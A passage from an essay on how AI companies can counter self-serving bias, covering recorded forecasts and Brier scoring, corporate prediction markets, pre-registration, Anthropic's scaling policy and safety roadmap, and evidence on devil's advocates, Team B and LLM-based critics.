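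An AI company can learn from past cases even though a new model may do things no earlier model could, because the cases only have to match the kind of mistake the company might be making. When it forecasts a delivery date, it can use its own past delays, since many of the same people are making the promises. When it promises a protection before the next release, it can check which of its earlier safety commitments it kept, missed or revised. And when its evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it can count how many earlier conclusions of that kind turned out to be wrong.

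A record of similar cases will favor the company unless someone keeps it carefully. A commitment that managers have quietly reworded looks like one they kept, and an evaluation that nobody has rechecked looks correct. If a company has run 20 evaluations, rechecked five and found two wrong, it might report an error rate of 10%, even though the rate among the five it rechecked was 40%. The 40% may overstate the error rate for all 20 if staff rechecked only the results they already doubted, which is a reason to choose some at random.

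Developers of fusion power face a stronger form of the same objection, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who recommend comparing a planned plant with other kinds of projects that are similarly novel and complex. They also quote Flyvbjerg's argument that the outside view helps most with projects an organization has never attempted. Novelty weakens the inside view too, because a team has little basis for planning something it has never done. However, one study in their review found that reference class forecasting outperformed other methods only when the class closely resembled the project. A company that can find only loosely similar projects should therefore use them to question a confident date and widen the forecast range, but not treat the new median as precise.

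The objection is strongest for rare disasters. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent, and a short record is of little help even with fairly common ones. Suppose a company has released ten models without a serious accident. If each release had a 10% chance of an accident, the company would still have had about a 35% chance of getting this far without one. At 25% per release, that chance would have been about 6%. Ten safe releases therefore make very high risks unlikely, but they are weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 10%.

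## Forecasts and decision rules recorded in advance

A company with too few past cases to learn from can start collecting them by recording its own forecasts. A recorded forecast is a probability or estimate written down, with a rule for scoring it, before anyone knows the result. This stops people from misremembering what they predicted, as some of the trial lawyers seem to have done with their goals, and after a few dozen forecasts the company can see any lean toward its own interest. Recording a forecast may not make it less biased.

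A company can also write down in advance what it will do about each result. In Bénabou's model, advance commitments help groups prone to denial. A decision rule can serve as such a commitment, provided the people who wrote it can't quietly change it.

### A forecast that can turn out wrong

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model with a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. "The filter should hold up well" is useless as a forecast because almost any result is compatible with it. A usable entry looks more like this (the details are invented):

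| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Within 90 days of release, will anyone show the company a single method that gets the model to answer at least 10 of 50 fixed test requests that the filter should block? |
| Who settles it | A security engineer outside the product team, who tries each reported method on all 50 requests |
| Forecast | 10%, by the head of the safeguards team, dated March 1 |
| Action before release | Below 15%, release to everyone. At 15% or above, release only to vetted customers until a second filter is ready |
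| Action if the answer is yes | Restrict the model to vetted customers within 48 hours |

The question is the hardest part of a forecast to write. Any employee can propose a question for Google's internal forecasting market, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, most people are terrible at writing them, so a team of moderators reviews every proposal. Loose wording does more damage when the forecaster has a stake in the outcome. If the question doesn't specify whether a partial bypass counts, the people who decide will usually have the same stake in the answer as the forecaster.

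Attaching an action to a forecast can bias the forecast. If a forecast of 15% would delay a launch, a team that wants to launch has a reason to write 14%. The company can weaken this incentive by basing the decision on the median forecast of several people who don't work on the product, while keeping the team's own forecast for comparison.

Acting on a forecast can also distort the forecaster's record. If a forecast of a 40% chance of a bypass persuades the company to add a second filter, and nobody gets past it, the forecaster looks too pessimistic even though her forecast was useful. She should therefore forecast the chance of a bypass if the company releases the model as planned, and the company should cancel the question if it changes the plan. The drawback is that forecasts that change the plan, which do the most good, are never scored.

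### Scoring the error and its direction

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose the safeguards team forecasts a 10% chance of a bypass for each of ten releases, and attackers get past three of the filters. Each of the seven filters that held adds 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the three that failed adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, which divided by ten releases gives a score of 0.25. If the team had forecast 30% each time, each filter that held would have added 0.09 and each that failed 0.49, for a score of 0.21.

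A manager comparing 0.25 with 0.21 might conclude that the team was slightly off. She also couldn't tell in which direction, because a team that forecast 50% every time would score 0.25 as well. The signed error, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, shows the direction. It is −20 points for the team that said 10% and +20 points for the team that said 50%. The first team was too confident in the filters, which is the direction that suits the company. Because each team gave the same probability every time, its Brier score equals 0.21 plus the square of its signed error, and the square is the same for −20 and +20 points.

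A company needs both signed error and the Brier score. A team judged only on signed error could bring it to zero by predicting a few trivial failures that it knows won't happen, but the Brier score penalizes those false predictions. It also rewards honesty, since someone who believes the chance is 30% but writes 10% can expect a worse score, 0.25 instead of 0.21. However, that 0.04 penalty is small compared with the benefit of a launch. And if the team sincerely believes 10%, scoring can't correct it until the results come in.

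Ten forecasts are too few to prove bias. If the true chance of a bypass were 10%, three or more of ten filters would fail about 7% of the time, while nine or more of 30 would fail only about 0.2% of the time. Both figures assume the failures are independent, but one attack may defeat several filters at once. A company will therefore learn faster if it pools forecasts on different subjects, such as delivery dates, test results and security incidents. When each question opens, someone should record which answer suits the company, because people can argue about that afterwards too.

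### Letting employees bet

The largest collections of recorded forecasts inside companies come from prediction markets, where employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time is trading at 54 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of on-time completion at about 54%.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Google's was open to all employees, and 1,465 of them traded between 2005 and 2007. The questions covered the company's quarterly goals, outside news and lighter subjects meant to attract traders. Employees bet play money, which the company converted into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter.

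The comparison with experts was fairer at Ford, which already employed specialists to forecast weekly car sales. Over 13 weeks and six models, the traders' squared error was 25% lower than the specialists'. With only 78 forecasts, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The final version of the paper, published in 2015 and quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*, gives the same figures. At Google, the traders' error was 27% lower than that of the company's own experts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But those experts had only divided the possible results into equally likely ranges so that trading could begin, and may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

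Traders can beat an expert and still be biased. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, looked at Google markets with two possible outcomes. On average, traders priced the outcome that was better for Google at 46%, but it happened about 20% of the time, counting each trade once. That is a signed error of 26 points toward the company's interest, larger than the one in the invented example. Bad luck for Google is an unlikely explanation, because its stock price more than tripled over the period.

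The bias was strongest where employees bet on their own company's work. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found it in markets on whether projects would finish on time, but found no clear bias in markets on product quality or demand. Koch's traders, who bet on outside events such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias.

At least part of the Google traders' optimism was probably sincere, though some traders may have been bluffing. An employee who bids up the chance that her project will finish on time makes it look better to senior managers, and members of a project and their friends tended to bet optimistically. But Cowgill and colleagues found that the optimistic bias was also 4.4 points larger the day after Google's stock rose 2%, and that this effect faded after a day. Bluffers would have no obvious reason to exaggerate more after the stock rose.

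By the end of the period the optimistic bias had almost disappeared. Traders with more experience and better past results made money by betting against the optimists, while unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. Longer-serving engineers at Google's headquarters were also less optimistic than other traders. The correction therefore depended on colleagues who knew enough to judge a project but had less at stake in it. An AI company may have very few such people for its main model, and if nearly everyone shares the same hope, there are few people to bet against it. The link with the stock price suggests that Google's staff did share some of their moods.

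### Accurate forecasts that nobody uses

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) argue in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* that a prediction market's value depends on the decisions it changes, so even an accurate one has almost no value if it changes none. They list more than two dozen large companies that have tried one, most of which gave up after a short time. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with academics did, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues are more certain that markets fail to catch on than they are about why, and they advised the lending company that commissioned their review not to adopt one.

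In a few cases, a market did affect a decision. A senior Google executive told a company meeting that Google had spent six quarters failing to hire a leader for a new project, and that employees had bet heavily against success. The executives changed their plans for the team and the type of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter. Ford announced that it had decided against a built-in vacuum cleaner and a branded bike carrier because of trading in its market on new car features. Nobody knows what these companies would have done without the markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to find out by randomly choosing which of Google's goals got a market, but calculated that there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

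They also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have had defensible reasons. They might already have known about the problems and wanted to keep up morale, or feared creating inside information that the company would have to disclose. But Bénabou's model also predicts this response when a group that has set up a safeguard receives bad news. A company that wants to keep forecasting after bad news should decide in advance who may close a question, and require that person to give a written reason.

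Google started another prediction market in 2020. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, and that the forecasts on the first 200 probability questions were fairly accurate. The market's most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no evidence that executives gave the market much attention when making decisions.

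Secrecy is part of the difficulty. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said of the first market that the company most wanted forecasts on things like acquisitions, but that anyone who saw the price would hold inside information. AI companies face a similar problem with the dangerous abilities of unreleased models. One way around this is to limit who can trade. Koch ran its markets with only 57 hand-picked traders and still got well-calibrated prices, although those traders had little to gain from being optimistic about the unemployment rate.

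Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second prediction market, has since become more doubtful that poor accuracy is what limits the influence of forecasts. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), he examines nearly 7,000 potentially useful public markets and finds categories, such as government policy, where the forecasts are accurate but there is little sign that anyone acts on them. He also notes that Metaculus, a public forecasting site where he used to work, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with minimal effect on institutions.

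Managers were free to ignore the forecasts from all these markets, so the markets don't show what happens when an organization commits to a response before it sees the forecast.

### What advance plans changed in science

The closest test comes from science, where researchers have an interest in finding that a treatment works or a theory holds. In pre-registration, they publish their hypotheses and measures before seeing the results. Without pre-registration, a researcher who measures ten outcomes can report the one that came out well as though it had been the study's purpose, and may sincerely believe that it was.

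*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviews 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on a public registry before publication.

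The most direct evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their main one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

But much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin think it unlikely that researchers had run out of good drugs, since regulators had already approved all the treatments, but they don't claim that registration caused the drop. They checked only that each later trial had registered before it published, and 18 of the 25 had started before 2000, so many can't have registered before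 they began. Registration could still have stopped their investigators from switching outcomes at the end.

Other comparisons find no effect. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers 169 acupuncture trials; 53% of the registered trials and 56% of the unregistered ones reported a significant main result. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. On average, 69% of the results in the pre-registered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, so writing a plan may have improved the research without making the findings less favorable.

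Registered reports are a stricter format, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

These percentages overstate the contrast between the two formats. Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, which is often the one researchers care about most, while van den Akker and colleagues tried to count all of them. Researchers also choose their format, and those who doubt their hypothesis have more reason to pick the one that guarantees publication. If at least part of the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that researchers who only file a plan can depart from it, and nobody may compare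 it with the paper, whereas in a registered report outsiders have read the plan and the journal has agreed not to reject the paper for a disappointing result.

By analogy, a company should expect little benefit from recording a decision rule that only the product team will see. The company is more likely to follow the rule if someone outside the team has approved it, checks the result against it, and has agreed in advance to accept an unwelcome answer.

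### Anthropic's forecast and its thresholds

AI companies have made public forecasts and promises that can be checked against this procedure. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks.

That forecast has a date and a fairly concrete description, but no probability, no test and nobody named to judge whether it came true. The period it covers has now begun, and people who disagree about whether the company was right can each find support in what current models do well or badly. It is also unclear whether forecasting an early date serves the company's interest, because an early date attracts investors but also strengthens the case for regulating the company.

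Anthropic's later wording is even harder to score. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. One reader might take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 50%, and neither could say the forecast had failed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a decision rule that set capability thresholds and the protections required once a model reached them. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this threshold, so it released the model with stricter filters and security. Anthropic credits the policy with getting many departments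 to work together on those protections. The rule appears to have changed what the company did, which is a better result than has been shown for most prediction markets.

The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if its protections were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, no longer committed the company to do so regardless of what others did. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and added duties, including the roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

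One reading is that Anthropic had learned from experience. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strongest security looked out of reach without government help, governments had been slow to act, and a company that paused alone might hand the lead to less careful rivals. Nobody should keep a bad rule just because they wrote it down. The 2024 version of the policy had also already warned that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

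The other reading is that Anthropic retreated. It gave up the promise as its models approached the abilities at which keeping it would have hurt the company most. Competition and slow governments were foreseeable in 2023, when it made the promise, and the people who judged that these were now good enough reasons to drop it worked for the company that stood to gain. They could have been sincere, as the mock lawyers were when they weighed the evidence for their own side.

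The published reasons don't show whether Anthropic had learned or rationalized, because the company would have given the same ones in either case. Forecasts recorded in 2023 would have helped. Suppose Anthropic's leaders had written down an 80% chance that the United States would have binding federal safety rules for advanced AI by 2026. The absence of such rules would then have been a surprise and a good reason to reconsider the promise. If they had written 20%, they would have made the promise while expecting the conditions they later gave as grounds for dropping it.

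Anthropic could also have listed the conditions for weakening the policy and named someone outside management to decide whether they had been met. The 2024 warning about competitors did part of this, but it left the decision to Anthropic.

Keeping a tally of every revision, with someone who has no stake in it marking each one as tighter or looser, would also help. The tally would track the direction of changes to rules, as signed error tracks the direction of misses in forecasts. If a company revises its rules only because it is learning, it should sometimes find that they were too lenient. After a long run of looser revisions, readers should discount the company's next promise, though the run wouldn't prove bad faith, because honest planners who underestimate how hard safeguards are to build will also keep having to loosen their rules.

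### Dated goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap gives outsiders more to check than the forecasts do. Each goal in the May 5, 2026 version has a target date. Some goals are easy to verify, such as publishing a set of policy proposals by July 1, 2026. Others need a measure of success that the public version doesn't include. For example, by January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have a way of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding weaknesses. The comparison will depend on how the company counts and weighs the weaknesses each side finds.

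Anthropic also logs its changes and keeps an archive of earlier goals, so it can't pass off a reworded goal as one it met. The log for April and May 2026 lists two completed goals: starting two ambitious security research projects, and finishing an internal report on how long to keep user data for safety purposes. The company then decided not to set a follow-up goal on data, saying it was already doing the work and didn't need a public deadline. Ten days before the first phase of the security research was due, it moved the deadline from May 15 to September 30 to free up people for more urgent security improvements.

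The company has pledged to try not to weaken its goals just because it can't carry them out. Moving people to more urgent work is a different reason, and may well have been the right decision. But a team that is falling behind often comes to believe that something else matters more, so an outsider can't tell from the explanation alone whether the company kept its pledge. If the original entry had named the kinds of work that could justify a delay, readers could have checked the explanation against it.

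Comparing dates also reveals conflicts between plans. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time its systems can automate top-level research, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. But its target date for the broad program of security improvements that took priority in May is July 1, 2027. If its systems can automate that research by early 2027, the company could have them for months before the security work is due.

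Anthropic's roadmap doesn't give a probability of meeting each date. Anthropic shares the full roadmap, including the parts it withholds from the public, with its board and all its full-time employees. Those employees could anonymously forecast whether each goal will be met on time, and the board could see the results. If employees gave a 30% chance of meeting a date that management presents as the plan, the board would learn this while there was still time to add people or delay a release.

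## Devil's advocates and red teams

If employees give a planned date only a 30% chance of being met, the board learns that they doubt the plan but not why. Someone still has to argue the case against the plan to the people who will decide. An organization can assign a devil's advocate, set up a decision red team (a group whose job is to attack plans and judgments), or listen to authentic dissent, which comes from someone who actually holds the opposing view.

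The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and authentic critics. According to Charlan Nemeth's article *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), in 1587 the Church began assigning a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

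At AI companies, "red team" usually means people who attack a model to find its flaws. A decision red team challenges the conclusion the company draws from those attacks. Suppose testers spend 200 hours trying to get past a filter and succeed twice, and the safety team concludes the filter is good enough. A decision red team would ask why the testers stopped at 200 hours, how long a determined attacker would keep trying, and how many successes would have led the safety team to the opposite conclusion.

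### Who picks the critic, and who has to answer

These critics differ in how much they depend on the people they criticize. The table gives the usual arrangement for each.

| | Assigned devil's advocate | Decision red team | Authentic dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the critic | Whoever runs the meeting | A senior executive or the board | Nobody, though managers decide whom to invite |
| What the critic sees | The same papers as everyone else | The underlying data, if its mandate says so | Whatever the person's job gives access to |
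| Whom the critic reports to | The group | Ideally, someone above the plan's sponsor | Their usual manager, who may back the plan |
| Whether anyone owes a written reply | Rarely | Only if the mandate requires one | Only if the company has a procedure for it |

A product head who picks her own devil's advocate will probably choose someone she finds reasonable, and even without meaning to, she will tend to pick someone who half agrees with her. A board member with no stake in the launch can choose instead.

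A critic who sees only a launch memo can find gaps in its reasoning, but she can't see a test result that the writers left out because they thought it was a fluke. She needs the original results so she can weigh them herself.

Requiring a written reply makes it harder for a plan's sponsor to acknowledge criticism without addressing it. Before the decision, she should respond to each objection by saying either what she will change or why she rejects it and what evidence would change her mind. Someone else should judge whether her reply answers the objection. The critic should also record forecasts, because managers have a fair reason to stop listening to a critic who can never be shown to be wrong.

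### The same argument from a believer and from a role-player

Nemeth ran two experiments to test whether it matters if critics believe what they say. In the first, as described in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each chose one of eight levels of compensation for pain and suffering, in steps of $75,000, and all chose less than $150,000.

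The experimenters had written the other members' messages in advance. Each participant read that two colleagues agreed with her. In some groups the third colleague also agreed. In others, the third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position.

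One could object that the participants didn't know what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared authentic dissent with three kinds of advocate. The group knew that the first disagreed with the position she was arguing and that the second agreed with it, but didn't know what the third thought. In every condition, the dissenter typed the same script over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

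The authentic dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. Even the advocate known to believe her own argument did no better than the other advocates. She differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

Nemeth's explanation is that there is little point in engaging with someone who is playing a role, because nobody can persuade her. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss. If a competent colleague has read the same test results and thinks the model is dangerous, either she or the people who disagree with her have made a mistake, and it is worth finding out who.

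Giving every critic the same script isolates the effect of the role, but outside the laboratory critics choose their own arguments, which probably differ too. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain from pressing hard against the dominant view and often doesn't. The experiments may therefore understate the advantage of authentic dissent. However, they measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and a group can think of more solutions and still pick a bad one.

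### Groups that already disagree

Managers can sometimes get authentic dissent by choosing group members who already disagree. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations. The researchers found out which option each person favored, then formed groups of three in which either all members favored the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Half of the experimental conditions called for a devil's advocate.

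Groups whose members agree tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made people less confident in their choice and so gave them more reason to look at evidence against it.

A company could easily copy the same method. Before a release meeting, someone outside the project could ask 20 qualified people for their private views and make sure the meeting includes some who would delay. But if all 20 want to release, no one can tell from the poll whether they agree because the evidence is strong or because they all own shares in the company.

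A devil's advocate may be more useful in a group that already disagrees than in one that agrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action. Participants said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers then formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed. Some groups appointed a devil's advocate. Over several rounds of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that both disagreed and had an advocate.

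One plausible explanation is that the advocate makes it easier for a real dissenter to speak. A member with doubts needs less nerve to support an objection someone else has raised than to raise it. If no one in the group has doubts, nobody takes up the objection. If that is right, a company should use the advocate to help people who disagree and should not expect the advocate to replace them.

This experiment also comes closer than the others to the situation of a manager defending her own product, because the groups were deciding whether to persist with something they had already funded. But less escalation isn't always better, because some projects that are losing money are worth funding again. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behavior was rational.

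### Is an advocate worse than nobody?

Nemeth argues that using a devil's advocate can backfire, because people who answer the advocate's objections talk themselves further into their original view. A company's release committee could therefore come out of the exercise more confident but no better informed.

In Nemeth's account of the first experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate thought of more points in their own favor than people who faced an authentic dissenter. This doesn't show that an advocate entrenches a group, because that requires a comparison with a group that heard no dissent. The experiment included such groups, but Nemeth doesn't report in that account how one-sided their thinking was. In the second experiment, the advocates neither significantly improved nor significantly worsened the solutions.

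Devil's advocacy has done better in studies that measured judgments or decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan. Among 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

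Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested a devil's advocate on a hidden profile, a task in which each member holds a different clue and the group can find the best answer only by combining them. Roberto (2012) explains that the groups had to solve a mystery. In some groups, the experimenters told one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups did much better than the control groups. Nobody observed what the advocates did, so it is unclear which instructions helped.

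The results may be compatible. Nemeth's advocate argued for a fixed opposing position, and the other members had no missing facts to draw out. Waddell and colleagues' advocate questioned people who each knew something the others didn't. Asking "why do you think that?" is much more useful when people hold different information, because the answer may contain a clue.

Both situations arise at an AI company. The security team may know about an attack that the product team has never heard of, and an advocate who keeps asking questions could get them to mention it. But when everyone has read the same report and discounts the same worrying result, there is no hidden information to find. Interest-driven belief is mostly the second kind of problem, so the better results from hidden profiles are only partly relevant to it. The participants in these experiments also had no stake in their first opinion,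 since they were judging a stranger's injury claim or solving a puzzle. People with a launch bonus at stake may defend their opinions more stubbornly.

Waddell and colleagues recommend a devil's advocate only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking and constructive conflict. They also warn that the benefit may shrink when the best answer is harder to find. Together, the studies suggest that a devil's advocate is usually better than nothing but worse than a colleague who really disagrees. The main danger is that a company will appoint an advocate and stop looking for colleagues who disagree.

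### Team B

A company that prefers authentic dissent still has to ask why its dissenters believe what they do. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment in which panels of outside experts challenged the agency's estimates of Soviet military power. A White House advisory board had complained that the agency was underestimating the threat. Two panels studied narrow technical subjects, air defense and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B.

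In some respects this was a model decision red team. Its members had access to the classified evidence, wrote a full report, and debated the CIA's analysts. They also reasonably criticized the analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war much as Americans did.

But the organizers had deliberately chosen people who already considered the Soviet Union more threatening than the CIA did. Several members opposed the arms control policy of the time, and Pipes and another participant, Paul Nitze, were active in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a larger military. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the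 Soviets might have deployed one that the United States had missed.

The members of Team B appear to have had the sincere conviction that Nemeth recommends in a critic, but it did not protect them from bias of their own. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 criticized the panel for representing only one part of the range of expert opinion. A second panel chosen for the opposite leaning would have helped, because the difference between the two reports, a form of the self-serving gap, would have shown how much the conclusions depended on who wrote them.

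An AI company could make the same mistake by staffing a red team only with people who have publicly called for a halt to AI development, who will find reasons to delay, or only with investors, who will find reasons to launch. Hiring both groups could be useful if the company records their forecasts. The Backfire estimate was one of Team B's more useful statements because it gave a number and a date, so people could later see that it was wrong.

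### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, while Israeli military intelligence was still confident that war was unlikely. Military intelligence afterwards set up a small permanent unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit, known as *ipcha mistabra* (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), writes papers that challenge the prevailing view and can send them directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers. Most corporate devil's advocates have neither a permanent role nor a way to bypass the people they criticize.

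In the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, the head of the unit warned more than once that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to Israeli press reports. The warnings did not change the prevailing view that Israel had deterred Hamas. They were also much less specific than a forecast of a mass assault across the border.

Authentic dissent also failed before Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an assault more than a year earlier. In July 2023, an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst believed the warning and had specific evidence for it. Direct access to leaders, sincere belief and good information can each fail to persuade people who are confident enough.

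A unit with a duty to argue the opposite will have a warning on file before many disasters, so the warnings alone don't show that this unit was right and its superiors were foolish. Suppose such a unit has a 30% chance of warning of war in any month (an invented rate), regardless of what the enemy is doing. The chance of at least one warning in the two months before an attack is then 1 − 0.7² = 51%, even though the warnings contain no information. To judge the real unit, one would need to know how often it gave similar warnings in years when nothing happened. Its superiors had the same difficulty in judging its warnings in September 2023.

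Successes are also harder to see than failures. If a contrary paper persuades commanders to reinforce a border and the enemy then calls off an attack, the paper looks like a false alarm. Historians write about Team B and October 2023 because they became notorious, so these cases can show how critics fail but not how often. A company can build a better record by logging every objection from its red team, the reply, the decision and what happened afterwards.

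### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model has advantages as a critic because it has no working relationships to protect and can be used in every meeting. In recent experiments, the difficulty has mostly been getting people to take its criticism seriously.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw an AI system's prediction before discussing the case. The researchers randomly assigned some groups a critic based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The critic challenged either the AI system's prediction or the group's majority opinion. It either made three points at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

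Only the critic that took part throughout and argued against the AI system's prediction improved accuracy significantly. That result is fragile (p = 0.047) because the researchers compared four kinds of critic with no critic, and one could appear to help by chance. The critics of the majority opinion, which most resemble a devil's advocate in a company, had no significant effect. But only 17 groups had the more active version of that critic, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

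The researchers deliberately made the AI system flawed by leaving Black defendants with relatively few prior offenses out of its training data. On the test cases, its predictions were right 37.5% of the time for these defendants and 62.5% of the time for everyone else. A critic would have been most valuable on these defendants' cases, but none of the critics reliably stopped groups from following the system's wrong predictions. Nobody had told the critics what was missing from the training data. A human red team that gets only the launch memo likewise doesn't know what the memo leaves out.

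The groups that improved most had the lowest opinion of their own performance. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. A staff survey may therefore mislead a company about whether its red team is working.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) relied on such ratings, so its findings call for caution. The study assigned 48 people in Korea to 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to favor a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group made one decision on its own and another with a GPT-4o critic that challenged the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

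With the critic, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, but participants did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. One senior admitted to ignoring the critic more as the discussion went on. The experiment did not measure whether the decisions were better.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a larger study with 24 groups, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) let juniors dissent in secret. A junior could send the model a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion among its other counterarguments. Juniors wrote somewhat more, but their sense of safety fell to 3.2 out of seven, from 4.3 without any AI. They watched the seniors dismiss their arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

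Across the whole study, about 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted, which gives little sign that the critic shifted power toward the juniors. Neither option was correct, so the figure doesn't measure error. The part of the study without secret messages doesn't count as a replication of the 2025 result, because it appears to reuse the same 12 groups. The juniors' average safety score with the critic and the spread around it are identical in both papers. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), by the same team, concludes that hiding a dissenter behind an AI protects her identity but makes her message count for less. This resembles Nemeth's finding about role-players, since in both cases an argument loses force when listeners think nobody believes it.

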